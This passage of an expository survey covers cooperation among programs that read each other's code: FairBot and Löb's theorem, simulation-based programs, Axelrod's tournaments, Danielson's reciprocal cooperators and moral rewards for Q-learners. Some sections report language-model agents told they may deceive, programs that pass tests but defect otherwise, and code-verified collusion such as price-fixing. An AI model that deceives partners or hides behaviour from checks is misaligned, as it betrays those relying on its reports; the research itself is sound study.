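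Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, which also begins by cooperating and then copies the other player. The simulations serve as the earlier rounds that a single-round game lacks. Tit for tat sustained cooperation in the repeated cap game when the chance of another round was above 1/3, and the same threshold applies here to the chance of another simulation. That chance is 1 − e, so e must be below 2/3.

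A smaller e reduces the loss to defectors but makes the chains longer. At 0.01, a decision takes a hundred runs on average.

With more than two players, the chains of simulations branch. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that in a three-player game each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. When e is 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the simulations may multiply forever. A program could simulate one opponent chosen at random, but then it may not have enough information to punish the right player. A defection by the second player may only be a response to the third player's defection in a simulation one level down.

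Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs with some of the early numbers removed, so every simulation starts closer to the first number below e. Programs with this shared sequence can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it.

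Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot always reach all the outcomes that programs comparing each other's text can. But Cooper and colleagues prove that they can approximately reach all of them in games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from each player's move. The public goods game qualifies because a unit paid into the pool adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others contribute. Four simulating programs could therefore hold each other to full contribution. If one holds out and the others stop contributing in response, the holdout gets little more than 10 instead of 20.

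### Proving that the other program will cooperate

The third construction replaces simulation with logic. Barasz and colleagues call it FairBot:

```
search for a proof that the other program,
    given my text, cooperates
if the search finds one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is much less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft.

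The argument uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In what follows, □P means "P is provable" in some fixed system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if the system proves "□P implies P", then it proves P. The system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the implication looks harmless for any statement.

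To see why, take a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. If S is provable, then so is "if S is provable, then P". The system can also verify that S is provable, so P is provable too. This shows that □S implies □P. By assumption □P implies P, so □S implies P. That conditional is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. Therefore □S holds, and so does P.

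For the two FairBots, let A be "Bill's program cooperates with Rose's" and B be "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's".

1. Bill's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B implies A. In the same way, □A implies B. Both facts follow from the code.
2. Together, they show that if □A and □B hold, then so do A and B.
3. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
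4. Combining the last two steps, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The search has to be long enough to reach it.

The proof leads to cooperation rather than defection because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A program with the opposite default cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two such programs defect on each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that swapping the two moves throughout a pair of programs always swaps the moves they make. They use this symmetry to solve the open problem of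 what happens when FairBot meets the more generous program. The symmetry implies that the two make opposite moves, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects while the generous program cooperates and gets 0.

FairBot as written isn't quite a program, because no procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds if the programs search only through proofs up to a certain length, say a million characters. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this length-limited theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

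FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, scoring 3 when it could have scored 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, so no proof search would ever fail. PrudentBot cooperates with its copies and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

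### What each construction costs

The table shows what each program earns on average against four kinds of opponent in the cap game.

| | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching program | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulating program | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 − e |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Different designers might also choose different constructions. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate. The simulating program copies FairBot's move, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will, which gives the circular dependence that Löb's theorem needs. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulating program, unless it requires proof that its opponent is nearly certain to defect against a defector,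 because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with defectors. The text-matching program cooperates with none of the others.

This is encouraging, though it is hard to say how robust these programs are. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is an intuitive idea without a formal definition. One might require a program to treat opponents alike if they behave alike, but this would not require a text-matching program to cooperate with a reworded version of itself. The two behave differently, since each cooperates only with its own text.

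Proof search is the hardest of the three to use on realistic programs. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a simulating program only has to run the network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, add that a network's parameters are a poor description of its behaviour, partly because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. They also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding how arbitrary programs behave. FairBot might therefore defect against a neural network that would have cooperated, because it found no proof. Even ordinary code has been hard to analyse. According to Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code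 and played at random.

All of these constructions also leave bad equilibria. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by changing alone, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game carries over in this way. This is a milder problem than the stag hunt that Gauthier's agents faced. A lone FairBot among unconditional defectors gets 1, the same as they do, so a designer loses nothing by trying it. But this advantage depends on which other programs are present. For any program, someone can write another that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else, so Barasz and colleagues conclude that no program is best against every opponent.

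### When a program can hide part of itself

Duclaux and colleagues have also given Viminitz's worry a precise form. In their model, each program receives a belief about which program it is facing, and this belief may be exact, vague or empty. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. They prove that if both players can do this, the equilibria without randomization have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

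Rose's program can react only to the information it receives. If Bill can change his program's move without changing that information, he gets the extra point for defecting without affecting her program's move, and Rose can do the same. Testing may not prevent this. If Rose knows only how Bill's program behaved on a set of test inputs, Bill can submit one that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. The tests can deter him only if his program can't distinguish them from the real game.

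So Viminitz was right about what transparency requires, even though the rule itself is coherent. Partial transparency can still help. Duclaux and colleagues tested programs that cooperate when they estimate a high enough probability that their partner is suitable. An opponent can exploit these programs if they receive misleading information. But in the experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged under replicator dynamics, a simulation of selection in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

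### What the proofs establish

Any one of the three constructions shows that "cooperate with those who cooperate" is a coherent rule. Each turns conditional cooperation into a program that halts, or halts with probability 1. Each is also stable, because a player facing it gains nothing by submitting a different program.

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Their setting assumes that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability and run computations that may be impossibly long. Binmore had already considered players who exchange their code in the 1980s, but he still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

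The proofs don't show that the programs are moral either. A selfish designer who expects to meet FairBot has reason to submit FairBot, since this earns 3 and defecting earns 1. FairBot's code doesn't refer to payoffs, fairness or harm. Its proof would still work if "cooperate" meant joining a price-fixing cartel, and Duclaux and colleagues use the same game as a model of collusion. Text comparison can also enforce the deal that gives Bill 1.5 and Rose 3.5.

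PrudentBot raises a sharper moral question, because it takes advantage of programs that would cooperate whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues defend this with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold could be in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would feel obliged to return the favour by infecting their friends. The example shows that unconditional cooperation doesn't always deserve cooperation in return. But PrudentBot cannot distinguish a trusting person's program from the virus, and would treat both the same way. A designer who thinks the difference matters has to program that distinction separately.

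### Language models that write and read strategies

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to write strategies for games with visible code and to interpret other players' strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings. Programs that used randomness were harder to classify. Models have improved a great deal since then. However, the test left out the hard part of the coherence problem, because an unconditional cooperator doesn't read the other player's code.

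In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game against each other. Over ten stages, the agents could read their opponent's latest program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some that they could deceive where it helped. The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can hurt each other by collecting coins of the other's colour.

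All three kinds of agent did best when paired with the cooperative kind. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, the simple payoff maximizers took over from every starting point.

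These results provide little evidence about cooperation through visible code, because the programs also played repeated rounds and could react to each other's moves. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat, which needs no access to code. A single-round game would have been a better test of whether models can base cooperation on the opponent's code, as FairBot does.

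Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program in response to the other player's code, using the scores and any programming errors as feedback. The method worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents forage together. But players in a coordination game mainly need to choose compatible moves, so success there doesn't show that the method would produce cooperation when players could gain by defecting.

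Glass's study comes closest to the original problem. Players submit strategies in ordinary language, and a language model reads both and decides whether the first player shares 60 units equally with the second or takes everything. The players then swap roles. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the two decisions together form a prisoner's dilemma. If both players share, each gets a payoff of 6.87, and if both take, each gets 4.11. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55.

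Mirror, one of the nine strategies, follows the circular rule of sharing with the other player if and only if that player would share with you. Glass notes that two Mirrors could consistently either both share or both take, and that no finite chain of reasoning decides between these outcomes. The judging model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge and not to the strategy, so a judge with the opposite tendency could make two Mirrors take from each other while still following their rule. Two other models judged the same games and agreed with the first on 96% and 97.5% of the decisions, which makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one model but does not provide the kind of guarantee that Löb's theorem does. Other strategies avoid the circularity. One depends on whether a population of the opponent's copies would cooperate among themselves, and another, called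 Chivalry, treats opponents as they would treat an unconditional cooperator.

Mirror came first with 59.06 points, just ahead of a strategy called Cooperation coalition with 59.01. Unconditional sharing scored 48.08, and unconditional taking came last with 40.43. The coalition shares with other conditional cooperators but takes from any strategy it classifies as too generous, including unconditional sharers. Only Chivalry punished it for this. Without Chivalry, the coalition would have beaten Mirror by about 2.7 points. In Glass's simulations of strong selection, the coalition's side also won from about 80% of starting populations, and unconditional sharers almost disappeared.

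## Tournaments and simulated selection among hand-written programs

Glass's contest belongs to a line of computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began around 1980. Axelrod wanted to know how to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma well. Theory gave no single answer because many strategies can be in equilibrium, so he asked experts to submit programs and had the programs play each other.

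### Axelrod's two tournaments

The first tournament drew 14 entries. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. In each round, a program scored 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit for tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points per match. Two programs that cooperate for all 200 rounds get 600 each.

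Axelrod published the results, invited new entries, and received 62. This time each round had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect at the end. The entrants knew which program they had to beat, but tit for tat won again. The legal philosopher Philipps (1994) reports in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that Danielson spent most of a weekend on a strategy he was sure would beat tit for tat, but it failed.

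Tit for tat wins tournaments even though it can at best draw a match, since it never defects more often than its partner. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first round and then defects too, finishing with 199 points to the defector's 204. But two tit-for-tat programs playing each other get 600 points each. In a field of eight defectors and two tit-for-tat programs, with no program playing itself, each tit-for-tat program totals 2,192 points and each defector 1,808.

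The top eight entries in the first tournament were exactly those that never defected first. Axelrod then simulated selection among the programs, and tit for tat became the most common. Harrington, a program that had come eighth in the second tournament by exploiting weaker entries, spread at first but collapsed once those entries had died out.

Danielson (1986), in *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT*, checked how much these results depended on the scoring. Leaving out each program's match against its own copy only swapped ninth and tenth place in the first tournament. He also ran ten generations of selection on that tournament's entries, once rewarding a program's own score and once rewarding a "universalistic" measure that counts everyone's gain. Tit for tat finished both runs with about twice the share of the runner-up, which was a different program each time.

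A third measure, equality of payoffs, might have given a different winner. Danielson imagines a game in which one player gains more from mutual cooperation than the other. A player who cares about equality would sometimes defect to even out the totals, and tit for tat would punish this like any other defection. Someone therefore has to decide what a rule should achieve before using a tournament to choose one.

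### How the field and the noise pick the winner

Tit for tat's victories also depended on which programs it met. Axelrod found that a more patient version, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. It came 24th in the second because other programs exploited its patience. In an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from the University of Southampton took the top places with programs that recognized each other by their opening moves. Most of these programs then played to raise the scores of a few others on the team at the expense of their own.

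The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* notes that tit for tat's success shows only that it is one equilibrium among infinitely many. Even the general finding that repetition supports reciprocity may depend on which strategies compete. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) report that "ambiguous reciprocity", a class of strategies that most models leave out, undermines cooperation in repeated games.

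Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident. If players sometimes do, tit for tat does badly against a copy of itself. Suppose Bill and Rose both play it and Bill defects by accident. Rose defects in the next round while Bill cooperates, then Bill defects while Rose cooperates, and they keep alternating. A second accident can lead them into constant mutual defection. In a very long match with rare errors, each of the four outcomes occurs in about a quarter of the rounds. With the payoffs of the cap game, they average 2 points a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

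Two other rules handle mistakes better:

- Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move last time, and otherwise defects.
- Forgiver cooperates unless it cooperated last time and the other player defected.

Which rules recover depends on whether the players move at the same time or take turns. The table shows how two copies of each rule play after one of them defects once by mistake.

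| | Both move at once | Players take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | they exploit each other alternately | both defect from then on |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | one round of mutual defection, then cooperation | two defections for every cooperative move |
| Forgiver | they exploit each other alternately | one defection in reply, then cooperation |

Simulated selection produces the same pattern. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) had the best-known rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma compete in a population of 100. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most successful cooperative rule when players moved at the same time, and Forgiver was when they took turns. But unconditional defection was the most common strategy in most conditions. Cooperative rules prevailed only where errors were rare or where cooperating gave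 the other player much more than the cooperator gave up, and they broke down completely when more than a tenth of moves were mistakes.

A tournament can therefore show that a programmer can turn a rule into a working program, and how well the rule does against specific rivals under specific conditions. Only further tests can show whether it would win elsewhere. The encyclopedia entry also warns that in any simulation, the code can make the assumptions hard for readers to find and criticize.

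### Danielson's players for a single round

Not everyone accepted Axelrod's results as moral philosophy. Rapoport himself had written that it would be "fatuous" to take tit for tat's success as a vindication of an eye for an eye. By Philipps's account, Danielson regarded reciprocity in repeated games as merely a mechanism of selfishness. He thought that a moral test needs a game played only once. His remark that "if one-shot games did not exist, moral theorists would need to invent them" appears in *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of his book.

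The players in Danielson's *Artificial Morality* meet only once, but each can find out the other's strategy before it moves. Danielson wrote them in Prolog, which he valued because a programmer can use it to state a philosophical argument and check whether the conclusion follows.

Danielson needs only four kinds of player to show his main result. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and an unconditional defector always defects. A conditional cooperator, which Danielson took from Gauthier, cooperates with any player that cooperates with it. A reciprocal cooperator, his own invention, cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own, and defects against those that would cooperate regardless. Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants, one who always sells at a fair price and one who does so only if the customer bargains.

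A conditional cooperator only needs to predict the other player's move, but a reciprocal cooperator needs to know the other player's rule, because an unconditional cooperator and a conditional one may make the same move for different reasons. Conditional and reciprocal cooperation belong to the first and second levels of Howard's theory, which have four and sixteen strategies respectively. Philipps calculates that a third level would have 65,536.

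Responding to rules instead of moves creates a problem when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Each will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, and neither can safely go first because the other would take advantage of it. Philipps suggests that players with the same rule should cooperate by default if the rule leaves their moves open, and notes that Danielson had proposed a more restricted version. The constructions in the previous section show that programs can settle such cases without circularity.

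Now let each of the four play the cap game once against every kind of player, including its own.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

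Both discriminating cooperators beat the defector, even though players meet only once and nobody enforces cooperation. This supports Danielson's claim that moral constraint can benefit an agent in a single prisoner's dilemma, at least when players can read each other's programs.

The reciprocal cooperator wins by one point, which it gains by exploiting the unconditional cooperator, a player that would never have harmed it. Without the unconditional cooperator, the conditional and reciprocal cooperators tie at 7 and the defector gets 3. The lead also depends on the default rule. If two reciprocal cooperators defected against each other, each one's total would drop from 11 to 9, below the conditional cooperator's 10.

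### The "moral monster"

Gauthier replied that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered the charge on moral grounds in a chapter titled "A Moral Monster?". He argued that conditional cooperators help defectors survive, because they cooperate with the unconditional cooperators whom defectors exploit, while reciprocal cooperators drive out the unconditional cooperators and, with them, the defectors.

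The payoffs in the table make it possible to check this argument. Let u, d, c and r be the shares of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, conditional cooperators and reciprocal cooperators in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Their average payoffs are

- unconditional cooperator: 3(u + c)
- unconditional defector: 1 + 3u
- conditional cooperator: 3 − 2d
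- reciprocal cooperator: 3 − 2d + u

In a population with only unconditional and conditional cooperators, everyone gets 3, so selection doesn't stop unconditional cooperators from becoming more common by chance. If they pass two thirds of the population, an arriving defector gets more than 3 and defectors start to spread. Danielson is right about this danger, and reciprocal cooperators remove it, because they always do better than defectors and reduce the share of unconditional cooperators relative to the other two cooperative types.

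However, conditional cooperators can deal with the defectors without this help. Once defectors appear, unconditional cooperators earn less than conditional ones because defectors exploit only the unconditional cooperators. The ratio of unconditional to conditional cooperators therefore falls. When it drops below two to one, defectors earn less than conditional cooperators and begin to decline relative to them. The outbreak then ends, unless the population is so small that the conditional cooperators die out by chance first.

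The reciprocal cooperators' protection also lowers the scores of those they exploit. If four fifths of the population cooperate unconditionally and the rest are reciprocal cooperators, the unconditional cooperators average 2.4 and the reciprocal cooperators 3.8, for an overall average of 2.68. If the remaining fifth were conditional cooperators instead, everyone would get 3. An unconditional cooperator gets 0 from a reciprocal cooperator, just as it does from a defector, so the protection does not benefit it.

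Philipps objects to the form of the argument. He compares it to the reasoning of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. By the same reasoning, he says, a state might get rid of careless consumers to deprive profiteers of their income, or asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis had nobody to attack. He thinks these examples about people make it plain that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. The comparison is harsh, since a reciprocal cooperator only declines to cooperate and doesn't kill anyone. But it does show why it is wrong to call the exploitation a service, since it harms innocent people who have not agreed to it.

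Philipps also doubts that exploiting those who are kind is more rational. A readiness to exploit others gives them good reason for distrust, as the standoff between two reciprocal cooperators shows, and bargaining over every deal takes time. He cites Max Weber's account of American department stores, which offered everyone the same low price without haggling. The practice began for religious and moral reasons and turned out to be very good business.

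Other players could also make exploitation unprofitable. Philipps mentions a rule that defects on reciprocal cooperators. Suppose a fifth program, a "protector", follows this rule but otherwise acts like a conditional cooperator. With all five programs in the tournament, the conditional cooperator wins with 13 points, the reciprocal cooperator gets 12 and the protector 11. The protector gives up two points by defecting on the reciprocal cooperator, while the conditional cooperator gives up nothing. Kraus and Coleman found the same difficulty with Gauthier's narrow compliers, who sacrifice their own gains to discourage greed for everyone else's benefit.

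The winner among these programs therefore depends on whether the organizer admits an innocent player and whether anyone is willing to defend it. Gauthier and Danielson disagree about whether it is wrong to exploit the innocent. Neither ranking can show who is right, because points measure only what each player gained.

### Chicken and the price of firmness

Danielson thought chicken was no less important than the prisoner's dilemma, and according to his book's summary, his moral robots did better than amoral competitors in tournaments of both. But in chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate with a defector leaves both players worse off. Philipps borrows the example of two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. If one stays at home during a storm, the other can save both farms by doing all the work. A conditional cooperator would stay at home too, and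 both farms would flood.

The chicken payoffs used earlier swap the 0 and the 1 of the cap game. With these payoffs, the four players from the round robin total 8, 4, 9 and 10, in the order of the table. The reciprocal cooperator still wins, but it gets 0 against the defector when it could have got 1 by cooperating.

Philipps describes a rule that takes this extra point. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, his "second degree bully" defects on unconditional cooperators and cooperates with conditional ones, but it gives way to unconditional defectors. If it takes the reciprocal cooperator's place and cooperates with its own copy, its total is 11. But the defector's total also doubles, from 4 to 8, because it now has another player to exploit. Giving way is in a player's own interest, but it makes unconditional defection more rewarding.

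Philipps concludes that chicken offers fewer strategies that are both moral and rational than the prisoner's dilemma does, so lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in situations that resemble chicken. Promises help in a prisoner's dilemma because a player who trusts the other's promise can cooperate without fear, whereas in chicken the effective tool is a threat to defect.

Differences like this make it hard to recommend one rule for all games. Late in the book, Danielson moves from fixed rules to players that choose their principles, for instance by testing and copying them. He argues that a player's way of choosing principles serves its interests better than any particular act or principle does. His games still offer only one way of cooperating. *Rational Choice for Machines* suggests adding dilemmas with several mutually beneficial outcomes, in which players would have to settle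 on one before they could cooperate.

### When the competitors are all cooperators

Danielson returned to the problem ten years later in *Competition among cooperators* (2002), which simulates reciprocators competing with each other. The paper starts from a model by the economists Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan. In their model, agents with reciprocal preferences give more weight to another's payoff when the other seems kind. Sethi and Somanathan had shown that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive selection, but they suspected that fewer would survive if they had to compete with each other.

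To test this, Danielson built evolutionary simulations in which agents with different reciprocal preferences played a variety of games. He found that reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperative outcome but did not guarantee it. Three patterns emerged:

- agents raced to what he calls the "moral high ground";
- preferences changed in unstable cycles;
- when he built in mechanisms for reciprocity, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

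The hierarchies suggest that the "moral monster" was not peculiar to one small tournament. Even when everyone reciprocates, selection can favour agents that take more from other cooperators. Danielson concludes that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, we should expect the interactions around it to be "complex, non-optimal, and resistant to change". Axelrod's tournaments gave a much tidier result, with a single simple rule coming out on top.

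### Judging others by what they do

Danielson's early players could read each other's rules. The program that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Bayesian Reciprocator has to infer them from behaviour. It also differs from tit for tat in having no fixed response to cooperation or defection. Instead it maximizes a quantity that includes other players' payoffs, weighted by how likely it thinks they are to be of its own type:

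U = own payoff + sum over the others of (other's payoff × probability that the other is of the same type).

Suppose Bill, a Bayesian Reciprocator, can give up 1 point so that Rose gets 3. (When each player has this choice and starts with one point, they are playing the cap game.) Giving is worth −1 + 3B to Bill, where B is the probability he assigns to Rose being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. He gives if B is above 1/3. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the starting value of B at 1/2, so the program begins by cooperating. As B approaches 1, the program will give up almost any amount that is smaller than the other player's gain.

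The program updates B by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a type that was likely to make the observed move. Suppose Bill starts with a probability of 1/2 that Rose is a Bayesian Reciprocator, 1/4 that she is selfish and 1/4 that she is an altruist who always counts others' payoffs in full. Suppose also that players make the wrong move one time in forty. If Rose keeps her points in the first round, only a selfish player would have meant to, and B falls to about 5%. But if Bill had just kept his own points, even by accident, a Bayesian Reciprocator in Rose's position would also have kept hers. In that case the same move by Rose raises B to about 66%.

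To tell retaliation from selfishness in this way, Bill needs to know what Rose believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by tracking only what an outside observer would conclude from the events that both players saw.

They tested the program in the Game Generator, which produces a new game for every decision. A player chooses whether to give up a randomly drawn amount of payoff so that another player gains a larger amount, often with several options. No two games are the same, so rules like tit for tat, which need one move labelled "cooperate" and another "defect", cannot play. In a population of ten, players copied the strategies of successful players, with occasional random changes.

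With an error rate of 2.5%, selfish players did best when each pair played only one or two games. With three or more games, Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type. With nine games, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of moves were mistakes. They could also succeed when nobody met the same partner twice, if enough interactions were public. The program needed no changes for this, because it learns from how others treat third parties as well as from how they treat it.

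Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added the program to the same repeated prisoner's dilemma competition that win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver had led. It became the most common strategy in nearly all conditions, whether players moved at once or took turns, and it sustained cooperation at two to three times the error rate at which cooperation broke down under the older rules. It tolerates errors because it accumulates evidence, so after a long record of cooperation it treats a single defection as a probable mistake.

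The program does not, however, return the kindness of altruists, who care about its welfare but are not of its type. Once Bill is 90% sure that Rose is an altruist, B is at most 0.1, so giving her 3 points is worth at most 0.3 points to him, less than the 1 point he would give up. He keeps his points, even though she will go on giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their program a "parochial cooperator" because it values only the welfare of those it recognizes as its own kind. It ends up treating altruists as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does, but takes longer to do so because altruists and Bayesian Reciprocators behave alike at first. It learns faster when interactions are public, because it can watch altruists being kind to players who are known to be selfish.

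The selection results also depend partly on which players were included, because the program's initial beliefs cover every type of player in the simulation and it never meets an opponent it has not already considered. The program is also sensitive to misperception. When every interaction was public but players misperceived at least 7.5% of what they saw, selfish players won, because players came to hold different beliefs while assuming that everyone had seen the same events.

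Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no player can fake the Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, because defecting exposes a cheat. The selfish players in the Game Generator are easy to catch because they consider only the current game's payoff. A more patient selfish player could act like a Bayesian Reciprocator while the relationship benefited it, then defect in the last game, when being caught could no longer reduce its payoff.

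## Simulations of learning agents with moral rewards

Danielson wrote out in advance how each of his players would treat the others. A learning agent works this out from experience, and the designer decides only what to reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed attempts to make such agents behave ethically and found that researchers changed the reward more often than any other part of the learning process.

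In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. A common method is Q-learning. For every situation the agent can be in and every action it can take there, it keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow. After each action it corrects the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q).

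The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards, as δ did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q, but it sometimes acts at random in case another action is better. When there are only a few situations, all the estimates fit in a small table, and researchers call the method tabular Q-learning.

By 2018, researchers had built prosocial learners, whose reward takes account of other players' payoffs, and inequity-averse learners, whose reward falls when payoffs are unequal. Both preferences promoted cooperation in social dilemmas, but other types of player could exploit the inequity-averse agents. Most of this work studied one preference at a time, but in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) compared rewards based on several moral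 theories in the same games.

### Five moral rewards and what they do to the game

In the 2023 study, Tennant and colleagues had two tabular Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken against each other for 10,000 rounds. Each learner saw only what both players did in the previous round. All moves were random at first, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero by the end. The learning rate was 0.01 and the discount 0.9. They ran every pairing 100 times and recorded the moves in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player got 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for being exploited.

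There are six types of agent. The selfish type learns from the game's payoffs. The other five learn from an intrinsic moral reward, which the designer computes from a moral principle:

- Utilitarian: own payoff + other's payoff.
- Deontological: −5 for defecting on a player who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0.
- Equality: 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff).
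- Kindness: 5 for cooperating, 0 for defecting.
- Mixed: β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with the kindness reward scaled down to 1 and β set to 0.5.

The effect of these rewards on the prisoner's dilemma is easy to work out, whether or not rewards this simple deserve the names of moral theories. The table shows what an agent of each type receives in a single round.

| | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect |
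|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological, if the other cooperated last time | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Deontological, if the other defected last time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Cooperation is the dominant move for the utilitarian agent, as it was in the cap game when the reward was the sum of both payoffs. This depends on the payoffs. If an agent got 6 instead of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, the two payoffs would add up to 7, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation, so the utilitarian agent would do better to exploit a cooperating partner.

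The equality agent no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma either, but its new game has two good outcomes. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1 because they leave the players equal, while exploitation scores 0.4, so the agent does best by making the same move as its partner.

The deontological reward is meant to express the norm of conditional cooperation, but it covers only half of that norm. It penalizes the agent for defecting on a cooperator. After an opponent defects, the reward is the same whatever the agent does, whereas tit for tat always defects in response.

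### Cooperation, exploitation and unfinished learning

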